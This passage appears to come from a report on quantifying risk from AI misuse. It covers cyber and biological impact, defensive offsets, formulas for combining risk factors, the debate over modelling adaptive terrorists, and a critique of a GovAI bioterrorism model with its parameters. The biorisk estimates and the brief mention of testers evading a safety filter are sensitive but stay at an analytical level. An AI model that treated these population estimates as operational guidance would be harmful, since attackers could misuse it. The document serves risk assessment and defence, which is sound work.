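The framework was tested on Australia using public data. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But it ranked second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting in the Global Health Security Index. The cyber indicators were also mixed. An international index placed Australia in its top tier, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

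Gandhi and colleagues did not combine these results into a score. They had no defined ideal or comparable data from other countries to judge the results against, and they say it is hard to know how much weight each indicator should have. The assessment also describes one moment, while a country's defences keep changing. Their firmest findings were a list of things Australia could improve, including its medical stockpiles and its cybersecurity workforce. The list is useful to an official planning a budget, but it does not include estimates of how many deaths an improvement would prevent or how much money it would save. An assessor would have to estimate these separately, for example by asking how many days sooner hospitals could reopen.

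Some of the indicators concern likelihood rather than impact. Terrorist groups in a country make an attack more likely, and DNA screening may prevent one. If an assessor has already counted both when estimating the number of successful attacks, using the whole framework to adjust the damage would count them twice. Only indicators that affect what happens after a successful attack, such as stockpiles and incident response, belong in the impact estimate.

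Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a developer might give less priority to a model's offensive cyber abilities in countries that are resilient to cyberattacks, and choose stricter safeguards in countries that are not. This works best if the developer can vary access by country and attackers choose targets in their own country. A criminal can use a model in a resilient country to attack a hospital in a less resilient one, so the developer of a widely available model needs to consider the least protected likely targets as well as the average target.

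The difficulty of recovery is also a reason to treat biological risks differently from cyber risks. Raman and colleagues observe that new physical defences against biological and similar weapons are often slower and more expensive than software fixes, and suggest setting a firm limit earlier for those weapons than for cyberattacks. OpenAI likewise expects few societal safeguards to be available against a new biological agent that spreads easily and kills many of those it infects. Another of its criteria for close tracking is that the harm is immediate or cannot feasibly be remedied.

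### When to subtract defensive benefits

Defenders can use the same capability as attackers, so an assessor estimating the net effect on cyber losses should subtract the losses that defenders avoid. Both figures must cover the same kinds of attack, the same victims and the same period. Defenders must also act on the model's findings, since attackers can still exploit a known flaw until it is fixed. Other benefits, such as higher productivity, may be good reasons to release a model, but they do not reduce the damage from an attack.

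Whether the net effect is good or bad can depend on timing. Suppose a new model adds $10 million a month to criminal damage from the day of its release, while defenders who use it save $15 million a month but need six months to get started. In the first year, criminals do $120 million of extra damage and defenders prevent $90 million, for a net loss of $30 million. Over two years the figures are $240 million and $270 million, for a net gain of $30 million. If defenders had access three months before everyone else, they would prevent $135 million in the first year, for a net gain of $15 million.

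Casper told the Harvard Gazette that open-weight models stay about six months behind the leading closed ones, and that he expected one to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If he is right, defenders with early access to a closed model would have roughly six months to fix flaws before anyone could download an equally capable model. Many organisations take longer than that to replace old equipment. Casper expects temporary disruption in cybersecurity.

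Defensive benefits are harder to subtract from the harm in biology than in cybersecurity. Raman and colleagues expect defensive uses to take longer to arrive in biology, leaving a period when misuse is possible but the defences are not ready. For example, a vaccine that arrives in the third year of an outbreak cannot prevent deaths in the first. It is therefore safer to report the harm and the defensive benefit separately, with dates, before giving a net figure.

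### Separating impact from likelihood

It is useful to estimate impact separately from likelihood, partly because the two involve different evidence and different remedies. Insurance claims and hospital records help show how much harm an attack causes, but provide little evidence of how many people are planning one. Good backups reduce a victim's losses from ransomware even if the number of attempts stays the same, while closing a criminal's account may prevent an attack without making the next one less damaging. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its compliance framework, where a model can increase risk by lowering barriers for malicious actors or by increasing the impact they can achieve.

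Capable attackers are both more likely to succeed and likely to do more damage when they do, so multiplying the average chance of success by the average damage can understate the expected loss. Suppose beginners make 90 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success, while experts make ten attempts, succeed half the time and do $10 million of damage per success. The expected annual loss is $450,000 from beginners and $50 million from experts. Averaged over all 100 attempts, the chance of success is 9.5% and the damage an attempt would do if it succeeded is $1.09 million. Multiplying these averages by the number of attempts gives an expected loss of about $10 million, roughly one-fifth of the correct figure.

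Multiplying the number of successful attacks by their average damage, about $5.3 million, gives the right total for today's attackers, but not if AI changes which attackers succeed. If a model doubled the beginners' success rate to 10%, there would be 4.5 more successful attacks a year. Using the average would put the added damage at $24 million, but a beginner's successful attack does only $100,000 of damage, so the actual increase would be $450,000.

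Assessors can avoid both errors by estimating likelihood and impact separately for each group of attackers, as long as they also consider whether AI moves people from one group to another. If a model let beginners carry out ten of their 90 attempts as well as experts do, the expected loss would rise by about $50 million, more than 100 times the increase from doubling the success rate of all 90.

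## Combining the factors: formulas, scales and hidden assumptions

Assessors who have estimated capability, adoption and impact still need a rule for combining them. Multiplying the three estimates, the obvious choice, gives the right answer only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give an explicit formula. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely a sequence of failures is to damage a reactor core. Their version follows the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm in the world:

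P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the assessor estimates a 20% chance that somebody misuses it within a year and, if that happens, a 5% chance that the misuse kills about 1,000 people. The probability of the whole scenario is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.9%.

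The formula has no factor for the size of the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues measure harm on a separate scale of six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. They sort likelihood into nine levels, most of which span a factor of ten. A table then converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. A 0.9% chance of 1,000 deaths is risk level 5. If the assessor had put the chance of misuse at 25% instead of 20%, the probability would have been just over 1%, which is in the next likelihood level and raises the risk to level 6.

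Wisakanto and colleagues call the formula a simplified example. They warn that the steps may depend on one another and that the number of opportunities for misuse matters. They also want assessors to write down the evidence for each step. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, that is partial evidence about the step in which an attacker defeats the safeguards. The assessor then has to judge how closely the test resembled a real attempt.

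The bands are broad because nobody can give exact probabilities for events without precedent, but multiplying them widens the range further. If the assessor knows only that each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, which covers three of the nine likelihood levels. Reporting only one of those levels hides most of that uncertainty.

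The table can also rank two risks in the opposite order from their expected deaths. It puts a 20% chance of 1,000 deaths (200 expected deaths) at level 7, but a 1-in-2,000 chance of 5 million deaths (2,500 expected deaths) at level 6. There can be good reasons not to rank risks by expected deaths, but people who do this usually want to give rare catastrophes more weight, and here the table gives them less.

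For each group of related hazards, Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level of any scenario, so that milder scenarios do not dilute the worst one. This can understate the total risk, because the risks of separate scenarios are never added together. Twenty independent scenarios with a 5% chance each have a 64% chance of producing at least one harmful event, but the highest single likelihood is still 5%. When team members disagree, they discuss their reasons and then keep the highest estimate, which tends to overstate each scenario's risk. Nobody knows how far these two biases offset each other. The method also separately counts the scenarios at every combination of likelihood and severity, which gives readers a sense of the total.

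### Environment, threat source and capability

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, combine similar evidence without multiplying the factors. They consider the environment in which a developer deploys a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables the harm. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses this analysis to describe how a particular combination of the three could create a danger. For example, a model that is skilled at finding software flaws poses a different risk when only vetted security engineers can use it than when any criminal can download it.

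The analysis leads to two kinds of limit. A "red line" is an intolerable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning tied to a concrete scenario that could contribute to one. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where routine deployment with monitoring is acceptable. The developer must strengthen safeguards and control deployment in the yellow zone, and suspend development or deployment in the red zone.

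A combination differs from a product when one factor changes by degrees. Halving the number of willing attackers halves the risk in a product, but changes nothing in a combination as long as one capable and willing attacker remains. Combinations are therefore more robust when nobody can estimate the number of attackers, but an official cannot use them to decide which of two yellow-zone dangers deserves more money.

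Shanghai AI Lab applied the method to 18 models available by July 2025. It placed none in a red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Newer models have long since replaced these, but the results show how much depends on the parts of the analysis other than capability. The experiments, which included hacking challenges and questions about hazardous biology, mostly measured what the models knew and could do. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said any further claim would need detailed threat modelling. It also tested whether groups of AI agents would work together to commit fraud, but assigned no zone because it considers the relationship between capability and risk insufficient to assess this danger. A combined analysis therefore needs evidence on every part, though not a probability for each.

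### Why multiplying scores fails

An assessor without probabilities might score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. Suppose one type of attack scores 5 for capability, 1 for adoption and 5 for impact, and another scores 3 for all three. The products are 25 and 27, so the second appears slightly worse.

Which attack is worse depends on what a point means. If each point stands for a factor of ten, the uneven scores represent 10⁵ × 10¹ × 10⁵ = 10¹¹ and the even scores represent 10³ × 10³ × 10³ = 10⁹. The risk from the attack with uneven scores is then 100 times as large, even though multiplying its scores gives 25 and multiplying the even scores gives 27.

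The product also depends on how the assessor numbers the levels, even when the attacks stay the same. If the same five levels ran from 2 to 6, the uneven attack would score 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 and the even one 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which reverses the ranking. If they ran from 0 to 4, the uneven attack would score 4 × 0 × 4 = 0. These scores are *ordinal*, meaning that they give the order of the levels but not the distances between them, and multiplication requires those distances.

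Adding the scores works better when each point stands for the same factor on every scale. In the example, the totals are 11 and 9, and the two-point difference correctly represents a factor of 100. But real scales seldom meet that condition. In the scales used by Wisakanto and colleagues, a step in likelihood is usually a factor of ten, while a step in severity is a factor of 20 at the bottom of the scale and more than 140 at the top. It is safer to define each level as a range with a unit, such as 10 to 100 attempts a year, and calculate with the ranges, because a formula cannot use a score of "3" as an estimate unless the range it covers is known.

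### When factors rise and fall together

Multiplying real quantities can also give the wrong answer if the assessor averages each one first, as in the earlier example of beginners and experts. Suppose an assessor considers two cases equally likely. In one, a new model is very useful to criminals, who make 100 attempts and succeed in 90% of them. In the other, it is of little use, and they make 10 attempts and succeed in 10%. Multiplying the average number of attempts (55) by the average success rate (50%) gives 27.5 successful attacks. But the two cases produce 90 successes and 1 success, an average of 45.5.

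The multiplied averages are too low because attempts and success have a common cause, the usefulness of the model. In general,

E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y) + Cov(X, Y)

where E is the average and Cov, the covariance, measures how far X and Y rise and fall together. It is 18 here, exactly the gap between 27.5 and 45.5. The error can also go the other way. If defenders were ready for a wave of 100 attempts and stopped 90% of them, but were caught out by 90% of a quiet 10, there would be 10 successes in one case and 9 in the other. The true average would be 9.5, while the multiplied averages would still give 27.5.

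An error of this size can change priorities. A different type of attack with 60 attempts every year and a 50% success rate would produce 30 successes a year. It would rank above the AI-assisted attacks if the assessor multiplied averages (30 against 27.5), but well below them on the correct figures (30 against 45.5).

Conditional probabilities solve this problem if the assessor applies the condition correctly. The formula needs the chance of success *given an attempt*, and most attempts happen when the model is useful. Across both cases, 91 of 110 attempts succeed, a rate of about 83%, and multiplying 55 by that rate gives the correct 45.5. Few experts would do this calculation when asked for a success rate. It is easier to estimate every factor within each case and average the final results. A *Monte Carlo simulation* (repeated random draws from uncertain inputs) does this if it draws the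 linked factors together. If it draws each factor independently, it repeats the original mistake. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) for scenarios that share causes.

### Missing scenarios and false zeros

The total covers only the scenarios on the list, however well an assessor combines the factors. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI might do harm, and try to make the search more systematic. In their method, assessors go through the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider what would become possible if it reached the highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They can then look at pairs of items, and trace events forwards from a capability and backwards from a harm.

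The search covers harm from a model that does something badly as well as harm from one that does it too well. This breadth leaves less room for detail, but Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question". They also say that no current method, including theirs, fully deals with dangers that nobody has thought of. An assessor can follow Kaplan and Garrick and assign some probability to everything not on the list, but that number is a judgement about the quality of the search and is not supported by any test result.

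Factors close to zero are another danger, because a single one can bring the whole product close to zero. Suppose investigators have examined 100 attacks of one kind and found no sign of AI in any of them. An assessor might put the share of attackers using AI at 1 in 10,000. But if the true share were 3%, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no cases. The assessor's figure could therefore be 300 times too low without contradicting the evidence.

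When an estimated probability is tiny, the chance that the estimate is wrong often matters more than the estimate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a step has a one-in-a-million chance, but sees a 10% chance that the true figure is one in ten. The average is then about 1%, which is 10,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of error. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved a factor that assessors could have set to zero, since no human attacker chose the target.

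Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to assign a lower likelihood when evidence shows that a model lacks an ability the scenario requires. But they also write that failing to demonstrate an ability does not prove its absence, and that most tests probably fail to draw out a model's full abilities. A model's poor test result can therefore justify a low likelihood, but seldom one close to zero.

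A gap in their likelihood scale can cause a large jump in the risk level. The lowest likelihood level, for events that are "provably impossible" or nearly so, covers chances up to 1 in a trillion. The next level starts at 1 in 100 million, and the published table assigns no level to chances in between. An assessor who thinks a scenario in the most severe category has a 1-in-10-billion chance has to round it down, which gives risk level 0, or up, which gives risk level 6.

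### Attackers who adapt to defences

A product of fixed factors also assumes that attackers will behave the same way when defences change. Suppose an attack on hospital network X would cost $100 million and one on network Y $80 million, and a criminal group always attacks where it can do the most damage. At present, only X is at risk. If the defender spends the whole budget on X and cuts the possible loss there to $20 million, the formula gives a saving of $80 million. But the group switches to Y and does $80 million of damage, so the real saving is $20 million. Dividing the budget so that the possible losses fall to $60 million at X and $50 million at Y would save $40 million.

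Terrorism analysts argued about this problem well before AI developers faced it. By 2008, American agencies were deciding which infrastructure to protect by using a formula RAND had set out in 2005, threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such methods could fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. In a later summary of his objections, he and Gerald Brown wrote that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms, which can reverse its rankings, that some terms lack clear definitions, and that it does not show how much risk a given defence would remove for its cost.

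In a passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox favoured a two-level model instead. The defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the smallest loss after that response. In the hospital example, the defender would divide the budget.

In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment and objected to treating terrorists' decisions like chance events. It recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their own aims.

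Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities and called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, and that in this respect estimating how likely a terrorist is to make a particular move does not differ fundamentally from estimating how likely an earthquake or a machine failure is. An expert who knows something about the terrorists' plans can include it in the estimate.

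Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to the risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the list. The attacker avoids the top two because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, and so chooses the third. The two attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might copy the experts' top choice, whatever it was, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

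### What the attacker knows

Keeping the assessment secret would prevent both results, but Brown and Cox argue that attackers can still know more than defenders. In their main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender hasn't prepared for it. The defender can cut that number to 100,000 for one plan only, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker wants only to succeed, so an assessor who relies only on the published odds expects plan B and spends the whole budget defending against it.

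The attacker may be able to do some research first, however. If it can find out whether plan B would work, it will choose B in the 60% of cases where the answer is yes and fall back on A in the rest. If it can investigate both plans, it attacks only when at least one would work, and Brown and Cox assume that it chooses A when both would. Their assumptions give these expected deaths:

| Defence | No useful research | Attacker can check plan B | Attacker can check both | Worst case |
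|---|---|---|---|---|
| All against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| All against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Divided | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Defending only against B is best if the attacker cannot learn anything useful, but worse than dividing the budget if it can. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which means choosing the defence with the smallest loss in the worst case that the defender cannot rule out. This favours dividing the budget, although doing so leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only against B if the attacker turns out to know nothing extra.

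With the same numbers, better information for the attacker makes attacks rarer but does not make the defender safer, because the attacks that no longer take place would have failed anyway. Without any defences, the chance of a successful attack is 60% if the attacker does no research and 72% if it checks one plan or both. This undermines another of Brown and Cox's claims, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans because some attacks then never take place.

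Someone who agrees with Ezell and colleagues could accept the whole table and still use probabilities. If the defender is unsure only about whether the attacker can check plan B, the two sensible defences have equal expected losses when the probability that the attacker can is 62.5%. The defender should concentrate on B if the probability is lower and divide the budget if it is higher. The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears because Brown and Cox concede that decision trees and game trees can represent what an attacker may learn. They object to analysts who leave this out, and they doubt that a defender can always find one correct probability for what the attacker will know.

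Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a measure of one's own knowledge, so their approach would allow a probability estimate however weak its basis. The case for guarding against the worst outcome is strongest when small changes in that estimate would reverse the decision.

### A success rate that points the wrong way

Brown and Cox's other main example concerns data that combine attackers of different skill. Its invented figures are as follows.

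| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both elite and ordinary attackers succeed about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. Type A attacks still succeed four times as often overall, because elite attackers usually choose them. A defender who sees only the bottom row will therefore strengthen the defences against type A. If this pushes elite attackers towards type B, their success rate will rise.

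An analyst of AI misuse could easily make this mistake by comparing the success rates of attackers who use two different models. If skilled groups prefer one of them, that model will appear to help more even if it helps less. Restricting access to it could then push skilled groups towards the more useful model.

Estimating success separately for elite and ordinary attackers would correct the error. The objection therefore applies to a formula whose condition is too broad, not to conditional probability itself, since "given that an attack occurs" does not specify who is attacking. Brown and Cox show that even the attacker's patience matters. A group that waits until its chance of success is 90% will succeed in a larger share of its attacks than one that attacks at 50%, but it will also attack less often. Separate estimates will not correct the error if the defender cannot tell the groups apart,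 and in the example only the attacker knows which of its members are elite.

### The exchange that followed

In a letter to the same journal, Ezell and Andrew Collins replied that intelligence analysts estimating the chance of an attack do consider what terrorists know, and that both Brown and Cox and the National Academies committee had overlooked this. They also complained that "toy examples" do not show that the proposed alternatives would work in a real, full-scale assessment.

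Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. They added that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and the formula's defenders had claimed that it was useful in general for setting priorities.

Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can fail, not how often it does. Ezell and colleagues had called expected consequences a "first-order indicator", which allows for some failures. Brown and Cox point out that nobody had shown the formula to perform better than chance, and the burden of proof does fall on the people who want to spend public money based on it. But neither of their articles shows that their own methods did better in real decisions about terrorism. Their evidence against expert judgement comes from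 research into forecasts of political events and conflicts. That research is a reason for caution about estimates of intent, but it provides little evidence about, for instance, a security specialist's estimate of how long an attack takes.

Game theory can account for attackers who adapt, but only if the defender knows what they want. In the hospital example, a group that cared about publicity might attack the better-known network whatever the damage, and the calculated response would be wrong. Brown and Cox prefer to avoid this problem through resilience, meaning defences that limit damage or speed up recovery regardless of who attacks or what they know. Offline backups at both hospital networks are useful even if the defender has misjudged the group's aims.

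The right method also depends on how many attackers there are. When thousands of criminals make attempts every year, their individual choices average out to some extent, and an assessor can estimate rates and update them as habits change. Insurers do something similar with burglary, even though burglars avoid houses with alarms. A rate is far less informative about one state agency or terrorist group that studies its target for a year, because a single change of plan can make the estimate irrelevant. For such attackers, an assessor learns more by working out their best response to each proposed defence than by refining the probability of an attack under the current defence.

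## A quantitative model of AI-enabled bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Righetti (2025) supposes that a trial finds AI has raised the share of science graduates who can produce a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He then estimates how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become and how many people it could be expected to kill.

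The attackers in this risk scenario are individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means one that causes more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years. Righetti chose this combination because infectious viruses can kill far more people than most other weapons, and because such small groups are among the least able to make these viruses today, so AI could help them most. The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. He therefore suggests treating its result as a lower limit on the total biological risk from AI at that level of capability.

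### The six parameters

The model multiplies six estimates:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A (actors): the number of people of a given type who could afford to make an attempt.
- L (laboratory success): the share of them who could produce a known virus if they had the equipment and nobody interfered.
- O (operational success): the share of those people who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection by the police.
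- R (radicalisation): the share who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon.
- E (escalation): the chance that a release causes an epidemic.
- D (deaths): the number of people an epidemic would kill.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" here), and everyone else. This avoids the mistake of multiplying averages that combine experts and beginners. His central estimates are as follows.

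| Parameter | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L at baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| L with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| O, in both cases | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R at baseline, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| R with AI, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for every group, with or without AI.

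For planning, the AI scenario also requires a second trial in which science graduates using AI would have to write attack plans that a panel of judges rated "satisfactory", with an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The results of both trials in the scenario are hypothetical. The actual laboratory trial with novices, described earlier, found no significant gain from mid-2025 models.

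The proposed laboratory trial of 100 participants might miss the effect it is meant to detect. If half of them used AI, and the true success rates were 11% with AI and 1% without it, the most likely result would be five or six successes in the AI group and none or one in the other. Five successes to none would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

### Checking the arithmetic

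At baseline, 19,500 people with biology doctorates (150,000 × 20% × 65%) could carry out an attack, along with 52,000 science graduates and 52,000 others. Multiplying each group by its radicalisation rate and adding the results gives about 0.0079 attacks a year. With a 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic, the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.16%. The same steps give 1.1% with AI. Righetti's own results come from a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 draws.

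| Result | Central estimates multiplied | Righetti's simulation (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to attack, baseline | 124,000 | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) |
| People able to attack, with AI | 1.13 million | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.16% | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.1% | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 4,000 | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
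| Expected deaths a year, with AI | 28,000 | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The probabilities agree well, but only if O is the share of people who get through. The chapter on the parameters defines O as a success rate, so the report's summary tables are almost certainly mistaken in labelling it the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". If that label were correct, 35% of the people with doctorates and 74% of the rest would get through, so more than 3 million people could attack with AI's help and the annual chance of an epidemic would be 2.7%.

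Other figures also differ between parts of the report. The executive summary gives O as 67%, 33% and 33%. In the parameters chapter, Righetti writes that he raised the rate for novices to 50%, but the table below that sentence lists 26%. If the rate were 50% for both groups without doctorates, the annual chance of an epidemic with AI would be 2.0% instead of 1.1%.

The two figures for expected deaths differ by a factor of two because the central estimates mix means and medians. Righetti gives a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million for deaths in an epidemic. If those deaths follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve with a long upper tail that he uses for most of his inputs, the interval implies a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. His estimate of 2.5 million is therefore close to the mean, and multiplying by it gives a higher result than the simulation's 2,000 deaths,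 which is a median.

Adding medians causes a similar mismatch. The median chance of an attack in a given year is 0.35% by people with doctorates, 0.1% by science graduates and 0.05% by everyone else. These add up to 0.5%, but the simulated median for all three groups together is 1%, because one unusually high draw in any group is enough to raise the total.

Decision-makers who want to know the expected number of deaths need the mean rather than the median. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their spread implies means of about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI. The increase would be about 50,000 deaths a year, about four times the 12,000 that Righetti gets by subtracting one median from the other. This estimate depends heavily on the upper tail, which is its least certain part.

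### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

Only part of the increase from 0.15% to 1.0% follows from the hypothetical trial of science graduates. Changing the inputs one at a time, with the central estimates, gives these annual chances of an epidemic:

| Change, added to those above it | Annual chance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
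| Laboratory success also rises for people with doctorates and everyone else | 0.68% |
| Willingness to try doubles among people without doctorates | 1.1% |

The trial result alone would roughly triple the estimated risk. The rest of the increase comes from two assumptions that the trial would not test. Righetti assumes that an AI model able to help science graduates this much would probably help other people too, and that more people would attempt an attack if they expected to succeed. Both assumptions are plausible, but a laboratory trial could not confirm that AI had made anyone more willing to attack.

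Righetti keeps O the same by assuming that two changes cancel out. AI would help people plan, but the people who reached this stage with AI's help in the laboratory would be less capable on average than those who reach it today. Help with planning therefore has no visible effect on the result. The direction of each change is a reasonable guess, but the model doesn't show that the two changes are the same size.

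AI also changes who poses the risk. The share of expected attacks from people with doctorates falls from about 74% at baseline to 21% with AI, while the share from science graduates rises from 20% to 61%. The number of people able to attack grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

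In a further scenario, Righetti assumes that AI or another tool also helps identify more dangerous viruses, so he raises E to 30% and D to 10 million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises to 1.3% (0.17–15%). Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year (4,000–985,000), mainly because each epidemic would be deadlier.

### How he assembled the evidence

The estimate of the number of actors has the firmest basis. About 435,000 people a year earn science degrees in the United States. Righetti counted 25 years' worth of these graduates, excluded those who could not afford an attempt, and scaled the total up to a worldwide figure.

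Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even people with biology doctorates would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He therefore relied partly on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events.

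Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti used past terrorist plots and the survey to estimate that, of the people who spend a month on an attempt, about a third would continue for three months, a sixth for six months and a twelfth for a year. The median survey respondent put a science graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months but 7% after a year. About 63% of successes would therefore come from the few who persisted for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate substantially, AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most give up.

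He estimated the chance of operational success from comparison classes, which are sets of similar events with known outcomes. In a database of terrorist attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases (21%). He set a lower limit of 6%, based on 32 plots to assassinate American presidents, two of which injured or killed the target, and an upper limit of 78%, based on 23 elaborate robberies, 18 of which succeeded. He then raised the estimates because people who have already succeeded at a difficult laboratory task are likely to be unusually capable or determined. This adjustment accounts for the link between L and O without adding a formal correlation to the model.

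Righetti gives fewer details about escalation because the subject is sensitive. He puts its probability at about 20%, rounded up from 16%, which is the product of three estimates: a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses it and an 80% chance that it spreads. He bases his estimate of deaths on records of natural epidemics since 1600. In most of his sources, the average is between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but it falls to between 400,000 and 1.1 million if the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded.

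### The estimate of willingness

The estimates of how many people would try have the weakest support, and they contain an apparent error. Righetti again uses the presidential assassination plots. In the parameters chapter, he counts 32 plots per 400 million people a year, or about 0.1 per million. In an appendix, he spreads the same 32 plots over the decades since the Second World War and gets one plot per 400 million people a year, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, since the 32 plots occurred over about 14 billion person-years (about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years). The chapter's figure is more than 30 times too high.

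In choosing R, he also considered past interest in biological weapons, the number of people with extreme beliefs, and the survey. But the appendix combines such evidence into a rate of one person in a billion each year (with an interval from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion), while the model uses one in 33 million for science graduates. If the appendix's rate applied to everyone without a doctorate, and AI still doubled it, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.12% to only 0.28%.

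The published count could also be too low. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts told him the true number of people with such intentions exceeded ten a year. Governments may have better evidence on this parameter than researchers.

The 90% intervals show how much less is known about willingness and deaths than about the number of actors. The figure in brackets is each interval's upper bound divided by its lower bound.

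| Parameter | Biology doctorates | Science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000–400,000 (10) | 10–40 million (4) |
| L at baseline | 5–50% (10) | 0.1–4% (40) |
| O | 40–100% (2.5) | 10–70% (7) |
| R at baseline, per million | 0.03–3 (100) | 0.003–0.3 (100) |
| E | 10–40% (4) | 10–40% (4) |
| D | 100,000–10 million (100) | 100,000–10 million (100) |

Righetti attributes most of the uncertainty in the baseline result to the willingness of people with doctorates and to the worst epidemics. Uncertainty about laboratory success matters more once AI helps science graduates, and a trial could reduce that uncertainty. But even a perfect trial would leave two inputs whose ranges each span a factor of 100.

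The interval for the total may also be too narrow. The chance of an attack by people with doctorates ranges from 0.02% to 6%, a factor of 300, but the total for all groups ranges from 0.1% to 8%, a factor of 80. This suggests that the simulation drew each group's values independently, so high and low draws partly cancelled out. But if Righetti has misjudged how many people want to cause an epidemic, he has probably erred in the same direction for every group, and those errors would not cancel out.

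### What the reviewers estimated

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts with different published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the forecasters. Participants read a draft of his reasoning and gave a range for every parameter. They then saw the model's estimate and made a final estimate of their own, which could differ from it. After seeing a summary of everyone's results, they could revise their answers.

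| Estimate (90% interval) | Righetti | Median of the 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
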